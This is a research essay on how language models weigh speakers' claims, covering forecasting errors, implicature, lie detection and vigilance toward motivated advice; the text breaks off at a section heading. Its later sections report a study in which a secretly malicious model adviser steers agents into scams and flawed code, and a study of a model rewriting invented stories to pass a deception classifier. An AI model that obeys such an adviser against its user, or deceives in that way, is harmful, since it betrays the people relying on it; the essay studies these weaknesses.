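The forecast on Brazil's circular economy bill fits less well with the idea that the agent accepts what politicians say. The question was whether the lower house would approve the bill between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled a vote that year but never held one. The finance minister had called the bill a government priority, but the agent treated this as one factor among many and gave a 30% chance of approval on its first run and 35% on its second. The stronger forecaster gave 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October, so the penalty was 0.49 for the agent's first run and 0.09 for the stronger forecaster.

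The missing motive was related to COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host in November. FutureSearch points out that the government did not want to arrive at its own summit without its main environmental law. None of the agent's 17 searches in the first run mentioned the summit. In the second run, the agent found the summit but still gave a probability of only 35%. FutureSearch calls this the opposite of taking politicians too literally, because the agent missed a motive they had not stated.

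In this case the agent gave too little weight to a stated position that turned out to be accurate. But it gave a good deal of weight to industry representatives who had called the text a "legislative monster" on 11 September, even though it had read that industry, government and opposition reached an agreement on 24 September.

A simpler explanation that would cover most of these cases is that the agent expects whatever has been happening to continue. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes an example that didn't involve judging any speaker's credibility. The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months during 2025, and the Opus agent gave a 95% probability to another amendment by the end of the year. But the September package had been a comprehensive overhaul, timed to meet an October deadline, and no further amendment came.

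| Question | What someone had said | What had been happening | Opus 4.6 forecast | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian strike | The next phase would be total | The dispute was escalating | 72% | No | 0.52 |
| US–Venezuela contact | Trump was ending outreach | Contact had just stopped | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Israel–Lebanon talks | The initiative had collapsed | There were no direct civilian talks | 3% | Yes | 0.94 |
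| Brazilian bill | The bill was a priority | Votes kept slipping | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| EU sanctions on Iran | Nothing relevant | Amendments came regularly | 95% | No | 0.90 |

In the first three rows, the agent would have made the same mistake whether it believed the speaker or extended the trend. The two approaches lead to different forecasts only for the Brazilian bill, where the agent followed the trend. One case can't settle which approach the agent generally uses, especially since a minister who calls a bill a priority has not promised that it will pass. The agent's handling of Trump's history of reversals is some evidence that it believed the speaker, because an agent relying only on past patterns should have given that history more weight.

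In both the strike and the sanctions cases, the agent found the crucial qualification but failed to use it. With the sanctions, it had noted that the September package might reduce the need for further action. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* also describes cases in which the agent reasoned to the right answer and then gave a probability that did not match it. If that is the underlying weakness, the agent may understand that a statement is a tactic and still produce a forecast that ignores this.

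The stronger forecaster's rationales partly fit this account. Liptay and colleagues had a model rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent each was in a rationale. Asking how the forecast might be wrong was among the top three in 37.8% of the stronger forecaster's rationales and in only 9.5% of the Opus agent's. The gap was much smaller for attention to powerful people and what drives them, at 43.2% against 33.6%. But the stronger forecaster's rationales follow a fixed structure that probably affects these rankings, so the rankings are weak evidence about how it reaches its forecasts.

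### The trouble with reading only bad forecasts

All the cases above come from one model's failures. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives a 75% chance to each of 100 strikes that unions have announced, and 75 of them happen. Its other 25 forecasts will each receive a penalty of 0.56. An expert who reads only those 25 will find a union leader's vow in every rationale, and may conclude that the agent is gullible because they haven't seen the 75 forecasts in which it was right to believe the union.

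The study's safeguards do not remove this problem. The second run shows that an error was not random, but a calibrated agent would also give 75% both times. The stronger forecaster gave the strike a 30% chance, which shows that a more sceptical forecast was possible at the time. But the team also used the outcomes to find the questions on which the stronger forecaster did better, so that search would miss cases in which its scepticism backfired. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their review leaves out forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. A proper estimate would need every question that depended on a stated position, including those where the speaker kept his word.

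It would also need to separate bluffs from delays. While writing and resolving forecasting questions, FutureSearch found that what a large institution announces almost never happens within three months, because institutions are slow. An agent that believes such announcements will often be wrong about the deadline even when the institution is sincere.

A much simpler setting provides better evidence on the selection problem. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used records of 42 students at a Chinese university playing a repeated game against AI agents. In each round, the two sides could talk before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Both did well if both cooperated, but a player did even better by defecting against a partner who cooperated. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, then predicted the students' choices. The analysis covers both kept and broken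 promises.

In rounds where a student had stated a choice, the models were 73% accurate when given only the earlier choices in the game and 74% accurate when also given the conversation. But the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when the student kept to the statement, and lowered it from 65% to 17% when the student did not. In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. The models gave these choices an average probability of 13% without the conversation and 69% with it, while students actually made them 40% of the time. The statements were therefore informative, but the models should have moved towards them only about half as far as they did.

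Zhang and colleagues also tried the kind of intervention missing from the strike case. They took rounds in which students had not announced the choice in question and inserted one sentence announcing it. The models' accuracy rose from 75% to 98% when the inserted sentence matched what the student did and fell to 8% when it did not, so the words themselves clearly changed the predictions. When the researchers instead gave the models a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the average prediction for the 53 difficult rounds fell from 69% to 40%, the correct figure.

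These were fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, playing a short game for points. The result makes it more credible that models generally rely too much on statements, but an agent that reads dozens of pages about a real dispute may not do so to the same degree.

It is also unclear whether people do better. FutureSearch presents gullibility as a rare case in which humans clearly beat AI, and says that most people would not have believed Trump as the agent did. That may be true of Trump, but the experts reviewed the agent's forecasts after the fact, and Liptay and colleagues report no human forecasts on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Houser in which human observers also overestimated how often people keep promises.

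### Newer models

BTF-2 may not be a fair test of newer models, because their training data can include the outcomes. The training data for Claude Opus 4.7 run to January 2026 and appeared to include some of them. FutureSearch has therefore built a successor, BTF-3, with 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026. Of these, 2,015 are yes-or-no questions, and the rest have numerical answers.

On the yes-or-no questions in FutureSearch's leaderboard (2026), Claude Opus 5 has a Brier score of 0.116, Claude Opus 4.8 has 0.130, and GPT-6 Astra, run at low reasoning effort, has 0.137. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, has 0.112. These scores can't be compared with Opus 4.6's 0.131 on BTF-2 to measure progress, because the questions are different and Opus 4.6 is not on the new leaderboard. In an earlier comparison on 1,907 questions, reported in FutureSearch's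 *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were statistically tied.

Nobody seems to have repeated the expert review on BTF-3, and FutureSearch has not yet published its paper on the benchmark. The closest thing is a check FutureSearch made for another purpose, to see whether Opus 5's training data, which run to May 2026, contained the answers. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the most and found no sign of this. Most of those wins were correct, sceptical "no" forecasts on questions with a deadline.

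That is encouraging for questions like the Nigerian one, where doubting the union's president and doubting that anything will happen by December lead to the same answer. But we can infer little from it about questions like the Venezuelan one, where a forecaster who doubted the announcement should have raised their probability of a Yes, and a general habit of answering "no" would have made the error worse.

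Some newer models also make the opposite mistake and give official statements too little weight. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions set at 1 July 2026. On 11 of these questions, searching for information moved the average forecast from better than a coin flip to worse than one. In one case the researchers traced, several models gave more weight to a specific launch window that had circulated on social media than to a newer official statement. Giving the official statement more weight would have improved their forecasts.

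## Understanding what is meant and believing what is said

A listener can be too literal in two ways. One is to miss what the speaker implies. Suppose Marta asks for 950 and Jonas writes back, "That is a bit above what I had in mind." A model replying for Marta might conclude only that Jonas had been thinking of a lower number, thank him, and wait for him to accept or decline. But Jonas meant that he won't pay 950 and would like her to lower her price.

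Later, when a different model is advising Jonas, Marta writes "900 is my last word". The model correctly explains that she is refusing to go lower and wants him to accept. But it also assumes she is sincere, and tells him to pay 900 because she will not go lower.

More practice with hints and irony might help a model that misses what a speaker means, but it would not help one that understands the speaker and believes a lie. Linguists study the first failure by testing whether models understand hints, while deception researchers study the second by testing whether models can spot lies.

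### From words to meaning

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed an account of how people understand more than a speaker says. He argued that listeners treat conversation as a joint activity and assume that the speaker is contributing something useful to it (the *cooperative principle*). They expect her to say as much as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what she believes and has evidence for, and to be relevant and clear. An *implicature* is something the speaker suggests without stating it. The listener works it out by assuming that she is following these rules or openly breaking one to make a point.

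Taken literally, Jonas's reply only reports his earlier thoughts, which would be an odd response to a price. If Marta assumes the reply is relevant, she must conclude that he won't pay that price. But if he wanted to end the conversation, a plain "no" would have been clearer, and "a bit" would be a strange way to describe a gap too large to close. So he is probably asking for a lower rent. Making a request in the form of a statement, as he does here, is a kind of *indirect speech*.

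A speaker can take back an implicature without contradicting herself, which linguists call *cancellation*. Jonas could do this by adding, "but I'll take it, the location is perfect." Marta does something similar when she says "900 is my last word, but ring me on Friday", since the second half weakens what the first suggested.

The *Rational Speech Act* framework puts this kind of reasoning into probabilities. It starts from a *literal listener*, for whom *Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives the standard formula:

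$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world and *u* is what the speaker says. *P*(*s*) is how likely the state seemed beforehand, and the last factor is 1 if the words are true in that state and 0 if they are false. Suppose Jonas thinks it equally likely that all of the furniture will stay or only some of it. If Marta says "some of the furniture stays", a literal listener in his position still gives each possibility 50%, because the sentence is true either way. A *pragmatic listener* also considers what else she could have said. If everything were staying, a helpful speaker would have said the more informative "all of the furniture stays", so he infers that some of it is going. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) describes the same inference as a chain of reasoning between speaker and listener.

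### When the speaker is an opponent

That inference depends on Marta being helpful. Bargainers cooperate up to a point, since they answer each other's messages and would both rather have a deal. But they are opponents over the price. According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), Goodman and Stuhlmüller considered the assumption of cooperative speakers the most limiting idealization in the Rational Speech Act framework. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic Conversation*, argue that theories built on strong cooperation don't fit talk between parties whose motives conflict, such as a courtroom cross-examination. They ask when an implicature is "safe", meaning the listener can treat it as a matter of public record.

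Speakers can also exploit implicatures because they are off the record. In *The Logic of Indirect Speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) explain hints as a way to make a request deniable. If a driver wonders aloud whether he could settle a ticket on the spot, a corrupt officer can accept the bribe, but an honest one has little to charge him with. In *Truthfully Misleading*, Reboul (2021) argues that a firmer statement persuades better but damages the speaker's reputation more if she is caught deceiving, so a deceiver may prefer to say less. "I'd struggle to go much below 900" gives Marta much of the effect of a firm limit, and she can still take 850 without having lied. Such wording may even be more persuasive. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* argues that people examine a conclusion less carefully when they feel they reached it themselves.

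Grice's theory covers what a speaker wants the listener to recognize, so the strategic purpose of a bluff isn't an implicature. Jonas wants Marta to recognize that he is asking for a lower rent. When Marta bluffs, she wants Jonas to recognize that she is claiming a limit of 900, but her plan fails if he recognizes why. So even a listener who understands exactly what she means is left with the claim that her limit is 900, which is false.

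Convention can blur the line between understanding what is meant and believing what is said. If everyone in a trade knows that "final offer" means "I am getting close to my limit", then that weaker claim is part of what the phrase means, and a model that took the phrase literally would misunderstand the speaker. American lawyers similarly expect some puffing about what a client will accept. Jonas is a first-time tenant, so he and Marta may have no such convention.

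### How well models understand hints

The leading models do very well on short written tests of this skill. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Some questions use short scenarios written for research, and others use existing dialogue, including lines from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. In the deceit questions, which are the most relevant to bluffing, a character says something misleading to achieve a hidden goal, and one of the wrong answers takes the remark at face value.

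The table shows accuracy on the English questions for the two best models and an older, smaller one. Guessing would score about 25% on most rows and 50% on the last.

| What the model had to recognize | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit, written scenario | 100% | 93% | 78% |
| Indirect speech, written scenario | 97% | 93% | 75% |
| Irony, written scenario | 97% | 80% | 53% |
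| Openly broken maxim, written scenario | 98% | 85% | 43% |
| Irony, sitcom dialogue | 95% | 85% | 35% |
| Openly broken maxim, sitcom dialogue | 87% | 65% | 40% |
| Yes or no from an indirect reply | 86% | 66% | 70% |

Each skill has only about two dozen written scenarios, and the English ones come from a collection published in 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data. But Cao and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it. They also found that models were more likely than people to interpret dialogue literally. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the share of their errors that were literal readings, while a general instruction to reason step by step slightly increased it.

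Real conversation is harder still. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) showed models an exchange and asked whether something it implied was true or false. On exchanges written for research, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%. On 50 exchanges from a collection of real telephone conversations, people scored 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

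A correct answer does not always show that a model understood the remark. In a control experiment, models often answered correctly without seeing the remark or its context. A model could likewise guess that a tenant wants a lower rent without reading his message.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested cancellation, where a speaker weakens or denies a belief they have just implied, as a hedge can do. To pass, a model must first consider the implied belief more likely than not, then lower its probability after the speaker's second remark. For example, a model that was 80% sure Marta had finished bargaining when she said "900 is my last word" would pass by dropping to 79% when she added "but ring me on Friday". Although this test is lenient, models did worse than people, especially on natural conversation. Qwen 3 32B Thinking did worse than people even when the second remark explicitly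 denied the belief.

This might be part of what went wrong with the Nigerian strike forecast, although the agent had at least recorded the union's hedge in its notes.

Threats and promises are also hard to interpret because they usually contain an "if". When Marta says "If you sign at 900, I will repaint the kitchen", she could, strictly speaking, repaint it anyway, but most people would take her to mean "only if you sign at 900". They wouldn't read "if you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge" as meaning that the soup is there only if they're hungry. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on sentences of these kinds. People adjusted their reading to the context, while many models stuck to the literal logic and some applied the "only if" reading everywhere.

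### Assuming that people are honest

The second failure resembles one psychologists have long observed in people. According to Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistent story or an obvious motive to lie. The average person relying on intuition alone detects lies barely better than chance.

Some models show a similar tendency. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people write short arguments on factual questions that many people get wrong, such as whether camels store water in their humps. They counted an argument as deceptive if the writer didn't believe it, even if it was correct. By this definition, someone who thinks the humps hold water but argues that they hold fat is being deceptive, although the argument is true.

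They then asked models whether each writer was being deceptive. They explained in the prompt that writers could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. The four models in the main test, GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, still called most of the arguments truthful. Across these arguments and several older collections of lies, the models were usually right when they called a writer deceptive, but they missed most of the deceptive writers.

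The models also had to explain their judgments, and Velutharambath and colleagues analysed the mistaken explanations from Mistral-7B, the strongest of the four. The model was using factual plausibility as a stand-in for honesty. One writer argued well that camels' humps contain fat without believing it, and the model classified the writer as honest because the information was correct. When it wrongly classified an honest writer as deceptive, the most common reason it gave was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science.

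Judging sincerity by plausibility would serve Jonas badly. A limit of 900 is plausible for a flat like Marta's, whether or not it is her limit, so a model with that habit would believe her bluff. It might also doubt a landlord who truthfully said he could not go below 1,500 because of an unusual arrangement with his bank.

These results are weaker evidence of gullibility than they appear. The best credible scores on the camel-type arguments were between 0.53 and 0.57 on F1, which accounts for both missed lies and false accusations, while random guessing scores about 0.50. But conventional classifiers trained on the same arguments also did little better than chance, so the text may contain nothing that gives the liars away. A judge without evidence must still answer, and "truthful" is the better guess in most everyday situations. The models tested are also old, and no comparable test of late-2026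 models has settled whether the lean toward "truthful" persists.

The tendency to answer "truthful" was also easy to reverse in the smaller models. When Velutharambath and colleagues told these models to reason step by step, the models called more writers deceptive but didn't get much better at identifying the liars. One prompt reached 0.73 on one set of arguments mainly because it led the models to call everyone deceptive. The larger models, which included GPT-4o, tended to answer "truthful" under every type of prompt.

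Models do somewhat better where lying is part of the game. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), model judges correctly answered 61% to 70% of 480 questions about dialogue from Werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide their role. Those judges know that somebody is lying, which Jonas's adviser can't assume about Marta.

### Rewriting lies

In October 2026, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) studied the truth default from the writer's side in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They trained a classifier to tell real personal stories from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. People and the model Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently. They had up to ten attempts to make an invented story pass as real or a real one look invented, with feedback after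 each. The final analysis covered 223 people's attempts and 278 of the model's.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed the stories in opposite directions depending on the goal. For example, they used more words about thinking when they wanted a true story to look false, and fewer when they wanted a false story to look true. The model made much the same changes in both cases, all of which made the story look more truthful. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a working understanding of what deception looks like. They suggest this may be because developers train models to be honest and often treat honesty as factual accuracy.

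The experiment is only indirect evidence of how a chat model judges a landlord, because it tested one open model as a writer and never asked it whether anyone was sincere. The model's writing style may also explain some of the result. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as real, compared with 53.8% on its first attempt at deception.

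The paraphrasing result matters because models often receive statements second-hand, as when Jonas summarizes what Marta said or a news agency translates and shortens a union president's statement. Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translation or summary might be enough to get a lie past the classifier. Any hesitation in Marta's message may be lost when Jonas types "she says her limit is 900".

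Gemini-3.5-Flash recognized deceit every time in the written scenarios, while models in the other study could hardly detect it at all. The two studies used different models, but they also gave them different information. The written scenarios set up a hidden goal and offer the correct explanation as one of four answers, whereas the camel arguments come with no story about the writer. A model may therefore recognize a lie quite reliably once it knows why somebody would tell it. Bargaining falls somewhere in between, since anyone can work out that a landlord wants more rent, but Jonas is unlikely to mention it in his question.

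### Misleading with true statements

Detecting lies does not help against someone who uses true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) study this practice, which they call *paltering*, in *Artful Paltering*. In PsyPost's report on the research, Rogers gives the example of Bill Clinton saying that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The present tense allowed the sentence to be true while listeners inferred that there had never been one.

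Paltering exploits the first skill, understanding hints. If Marta mentions that another couple is coming at five, Jonas infers that they want the flat, since otherwise she would have no reason to bring it up. If they are actually coming to collect a sofa, her true statement has misled him, though it would not have misled a completely literal listener.

To protect himself, Jonas has to consider how Marta chose what to tell him. Suppose five people have viewed the flat, and Jonas thinks it equally likely that four of them loved it or that only one did. Marta says truthfully, "A man who came on Saturday loved it." If she picked a viewer at random, she would be four times as likely to say this if four viewers loved the flat than if only one did, so Jonas should be 80% sure that four did. If she would always mention a viewer who loved it, she would be equally likely to say this in either case,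 so he should stay at 50%.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, simulated credulous and vigilant listeners. Credulous listeners assumed that the speaker meant to inform them, so they learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners allowed for a possible agenda by considering what else the speaker could have said. They got closer to the truth even when the speaker cared only about persuading them, but they needed more evidence.

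A selective speaker can also give herself away. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, add a persuasive motive to the Rational Speech Act speaker:

$$U(u; w) = U_{\text{epi}}(u; w) + \beta\, U_{\text{pers}}(u; w^*)$$

The first term rewards the speaker for statements that lead the listener to the true state *w*. The second rewards her for moving him towards *w*\*, the state she wants him to believe in, and β is how much she cares about that. If β is zero, she is the helpful speaker from before. If β is large, she will use the strongest true statement that supports her side, so a weak statement is evidence against it. If the best Marta can say is "a man who came on Saturday stayed for ten minutes", Jonas should suspect that nobody loved the flat. In Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins's experiment, this account of the listener explained people's judgements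 better than the alternatives they tried.

Models also seem to have trouble with selective truth. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) shows that a series of individually true posts can lead agents to a false conclusion. In *What’s Left Unsaid?* (2026), open models that read both images and text had marked difficulty recognizing news previews that mislead by omission.

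It is less clear how often anyone misleads with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade somebody to choose a particular answer. Misleading but true statements were associated with greater success, but persuaders used them without also saying something false in only 51 conversations. That count is rough because the study's judges, both people and models, agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. A landlord or lawyer who could be sued for lying about a fact has more reason to stick to the truth than these persuaders did.

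### What this means for a "final offer"

"This is my final offer" is easy to understand because it contains no irony and hardly any implied meaning. A model that scores 97% on indirect speech is unlikely to miss that the speaker is trying to close the deal. Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for why a leading model would take a bare final offer at face value. It is a better explanation when the offer is hedged or conditional, when it comes in the middle of a long, untidy conversation, or when the model is small.

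Assuming sincerity fits better, because an adviser that did so would be able to explain what Marta wants and still tell Jonas to pay. But the direct evidence that models assume sincerity comes mostly from older models judging essays about camels and similar subjects. Velutharambath and colleagues survey the collections of lies that researchers use, which contain opinions on abortion, hotel reviews, personal stories, court testimony and party games. None of the collections they list consists of people haggling over a price, and the closest comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances.

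These tests also don't suit final offers well, because they define a lie as a claim that the speaker does not believe. If Marta means it when she calls her offer final but would later accept less, a perfect lie detector will classify her as honest, and Jonas will still overpay by signing at once.

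## Weighing a speaker's motives

Jonas knows that Marta would like more rent, and he can allow for that even if nothing in her message gives her away. *Vigilance* means adjusting belief in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. The idea goes back to *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people depend so heavily on what others tell them that they need mental defences against accidental and deliberate misinformation.

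A vigilant listener considers the speaker's competence (whether she knows what she is talking about) and her motive for speaking. Marta surely knows what the letting agency has offered her, so Jonas only has to consider her motive. The president of the Nigerian university union was a harder case because he could have been sincere and still misjudged what his union would do.

### A listener who reasons backwards

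Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, extend the Rational Speech Act framework to speakers who want something for themselves. The speaker in their model cares about what the listener will do after hearing her. She values each action *a* he might take at

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here *R*<sub>L</sub> is what the action is worth to the listener, *R*<sub>S</sub> is what it is worth to the speaker, and λ is her benevolence. A speaker with a λ of 1 cares only about the listener, and one with a λ of 0 cares only about herself. She then chooses a statement *u* with probability

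$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\, \pi_L(a \mid u)\Big\}$$

where π<sub>L</sub>(*a* | *u*) is the chance that a naive listener would take action *a* after hearing *u*, and β is how reliably she picks the statement that serves her best. The vigilant listener knows all this and works backwards from what she said:

$$P(R_L \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid R_L, R_S, \lambda)\, P(R_L)\, P(R_S)\, P(\lambda)$$

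The listener again uses Bayes' rule, but the speaker's motives now determine how likely she is to make each statement. If he is unsure how benevolent she is or what she stands to gain, he averages over the possibilities.

Suppose a letting agent shows Jonas two flats, A and B, and recommends A. Each flat has a 50% chance of suiting him, independently of the other, and the agent knows which do. A flat is worth 1 to Jonas if it suits him and 0 if it doesn't, and a commission is worth 1 to the agent. For simplicity, assume that she expects him to follow her advice, always recommends the flat with the higher joint value, and tosses a coin if they tie.

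| Commission | λ | When she recommends A | Chance that A suits Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither flat | 0.7 | When only A suits him, and half the time when both or neither do | 75% |
| On A | 0.7 | Always, unless only B suits him | 67% |
| On A | 0.3 | Always | 50% |
| On B | 0.7 | When only A suits him | 100% |

The fairly benevolent agent values A at 0.3 for her commission, plus 0.7 if it suits Jonas. She values B at 0.7 if it suits him and at nothing otherwise, so she recommends B only if B suits him and A does not. She recommends A in the other three of the four equally likely situations, and A suits him in two of those three. The more selfish agent values A at 0.7 or more and B at 0.3 or less, so she always recommends A, and Jonas learns nothing from her recommendation.

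The commission weakens the recommendation because it offers another explanation for why the agent made it, an effect known as *explaining away*. Marta's claim about her limit is weakened in the same way, because it serves her interests. But if she mentioned that the neighbours play the drums at night, he should believe her, just as he should trust an agent who gives up a commission, because she would be speaking against her own interests.

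People seem to reason roughly like this. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 American adults judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a drug. Each scenario had 16 versions, combining four speakers with four incentives. For example, the person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match.

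However, a much cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence, explained the judgements about equally well. Its predictions differ clearly from the full model's only when the speaker's and listener's payoffs are linked. In a second experiment, with 555 adults, the speaker and listener split the referral bonus or shared interests in some other way. People then trusted a recommendation more when the speaker's incentive was larger, which only the full model predicts.

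By contrast, when Marta and Jonas bargain over rent, Jonas loses whatever Marta gains. The model can represent opposed payoffs, but neither experiment tested them.

### Advice, bonuses and advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, applied these ideas to language models. They began with a guessing game in which one player estimates how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. A second player does the same with a harder picture that has the same answer. The second player then sees a number from the first and may revise the guess. That number is either advice, which need not be honest, or the first player's actual guess, which the second player has "spied" on.

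GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards another player's guess when they had spied on it than when they received it as advice. They also moved further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed. People show both patterns too. But when the models reasoned step by step before revising, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, compared with 34% for people who received advice and 37% for people who spied. The models' first guesses were worse than people's, which gave them more reason to revise, but that does not explain why the same models moved less when they answered without reasoning.

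Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models the credit card, house and drug scenarios. Each model rated how benevolent the speaker was, how much she would value the incentive, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers fed the first two ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the third. This tests whether a language model's ratings are consistent with each other, so it can score well even if its opinion of strangers or doctors is wrong.

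The four large models without built-in reasoning had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational model. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, and three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener itself, but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation, as Jonas's adviser does. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results, including the reasoning models' poor scores, are out of date.

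A model can also be quite credulous and still get a high correlation in this test. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every option 20 points too high would get the same score. The crude subtraction rule would probably do well too, because the payoffs in these scenarios were independent. Each model also rated all 16 versions in one conversation, which made the changing bonus hard to overlook.

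In their last experiment, Wu and colleagues used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and pay attention to its intentions and incentives. All 12 correlations rose, with 8 of the increases statistically significant, and the highest reached 0.31. Even with this sentence, the models did better on the shortest quarter of the messages than on the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, the correlations were essentially zero for both quarters.

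### Whether the advertisement scores show a failure

Wu and colleagues conclude that vigilance weakens in realistic settings, where other information distracts the language models. But the rational model could also be the wrong standard for a real advertisement. It predicts a product's quality only from the speaker's benevolence and incentive, while the advertisement may also mention a free trial, a money-back guarantee or a feature the viewer needs. A sensible viewer would consider these, so her ratings would differ from the rational model's predictions. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the language models may have used information about the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out.

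The choice of messages may also have lowered the correlations, because a factor that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in anything else. Every channel in the sample was taking money from a sponsor, so incentives probably varied much less than in the scenarios, where a bonus could be nothing or $1,000.

The extra sentence was an instruction to attend to intentions and incentives, the only two factors in the rational model, so it is unsurprising that the language models' ratings moved closer to the rational model's predictions. The experiment had no independent measure of how good the products were, so it could not show whether the ratings became more accurate. It also did not include people's ratings of the same messages, which might have had low correlations with the rational model's predictions too.

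The advertisement experiment is good evidence that the models' ratings depended little on motives by default. It is weaker evidence that this was a mistake, because showing a mistake requires right answers to compare the ratings with.

### When somebody gives bad advice on purpose

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models from that year, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. In an online shopping task, an agent sees four real listings for the same kind of item and must choose the best deal. One listing is a scam that the website later removed. Before the agent chooses, it receives a short suggestion from another model, GPT-5, which has secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

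In one case the item was a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. The malicious adviser praised a convertible at about half the price of the most expensive cars and urged the agent to keep the savings. The benevolent adviser recommended a car with more than $35,000 of recent, documented work and warned that the convertible was suspiciously cheap.

| Average success of the six models | Online shopping | All three tasks |
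|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 68% | 71% |
| Malicious adviser | 22% | 31% |
| Benevolent adviser | 92% | 91% |

The other tasks involved finding a safe download among dangerous websites and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw without adding another. Across all three tasks, malicious advice lowered success by about 41 percentage points. Shopping agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than the 25% expected from choosing a listing at random. Models that did well on a task without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

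Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). The malicious adviser's recommendations averaged −0.47, and the benevolent adviser's averaged +0.54. In the shopping task, the averages were −0.48 and +0.65. The models could therefore often tell that a listing was bad, but frequently chose it anyway. Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust in the adviser and suggest that preference training may have caused it.

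The models' behavior is partly defensible. The agent's instructions mentioned the adviser without giving any reason to distrust it, and someone who sets up a shopping agent with an adviser normally wants the agent to listen. The malicious adviser had no visible commission or other motive. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can recognize bad intentions from the advice itself, which is harder than discounting advice from someone who obviously wants a sale. Still, the agents had to avoid scams, and they could see the prices.

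The task sets are also small, with 4 download tasks, 10 shopping tasks and 10 coding tasks. A single download task can change a model's success rate by 25 points, so comparisons between individual models mean little. The overall drop is too large and widespread to come from chance results on a few tasks, although all six models faced the same 24 tasks and the same adviser.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

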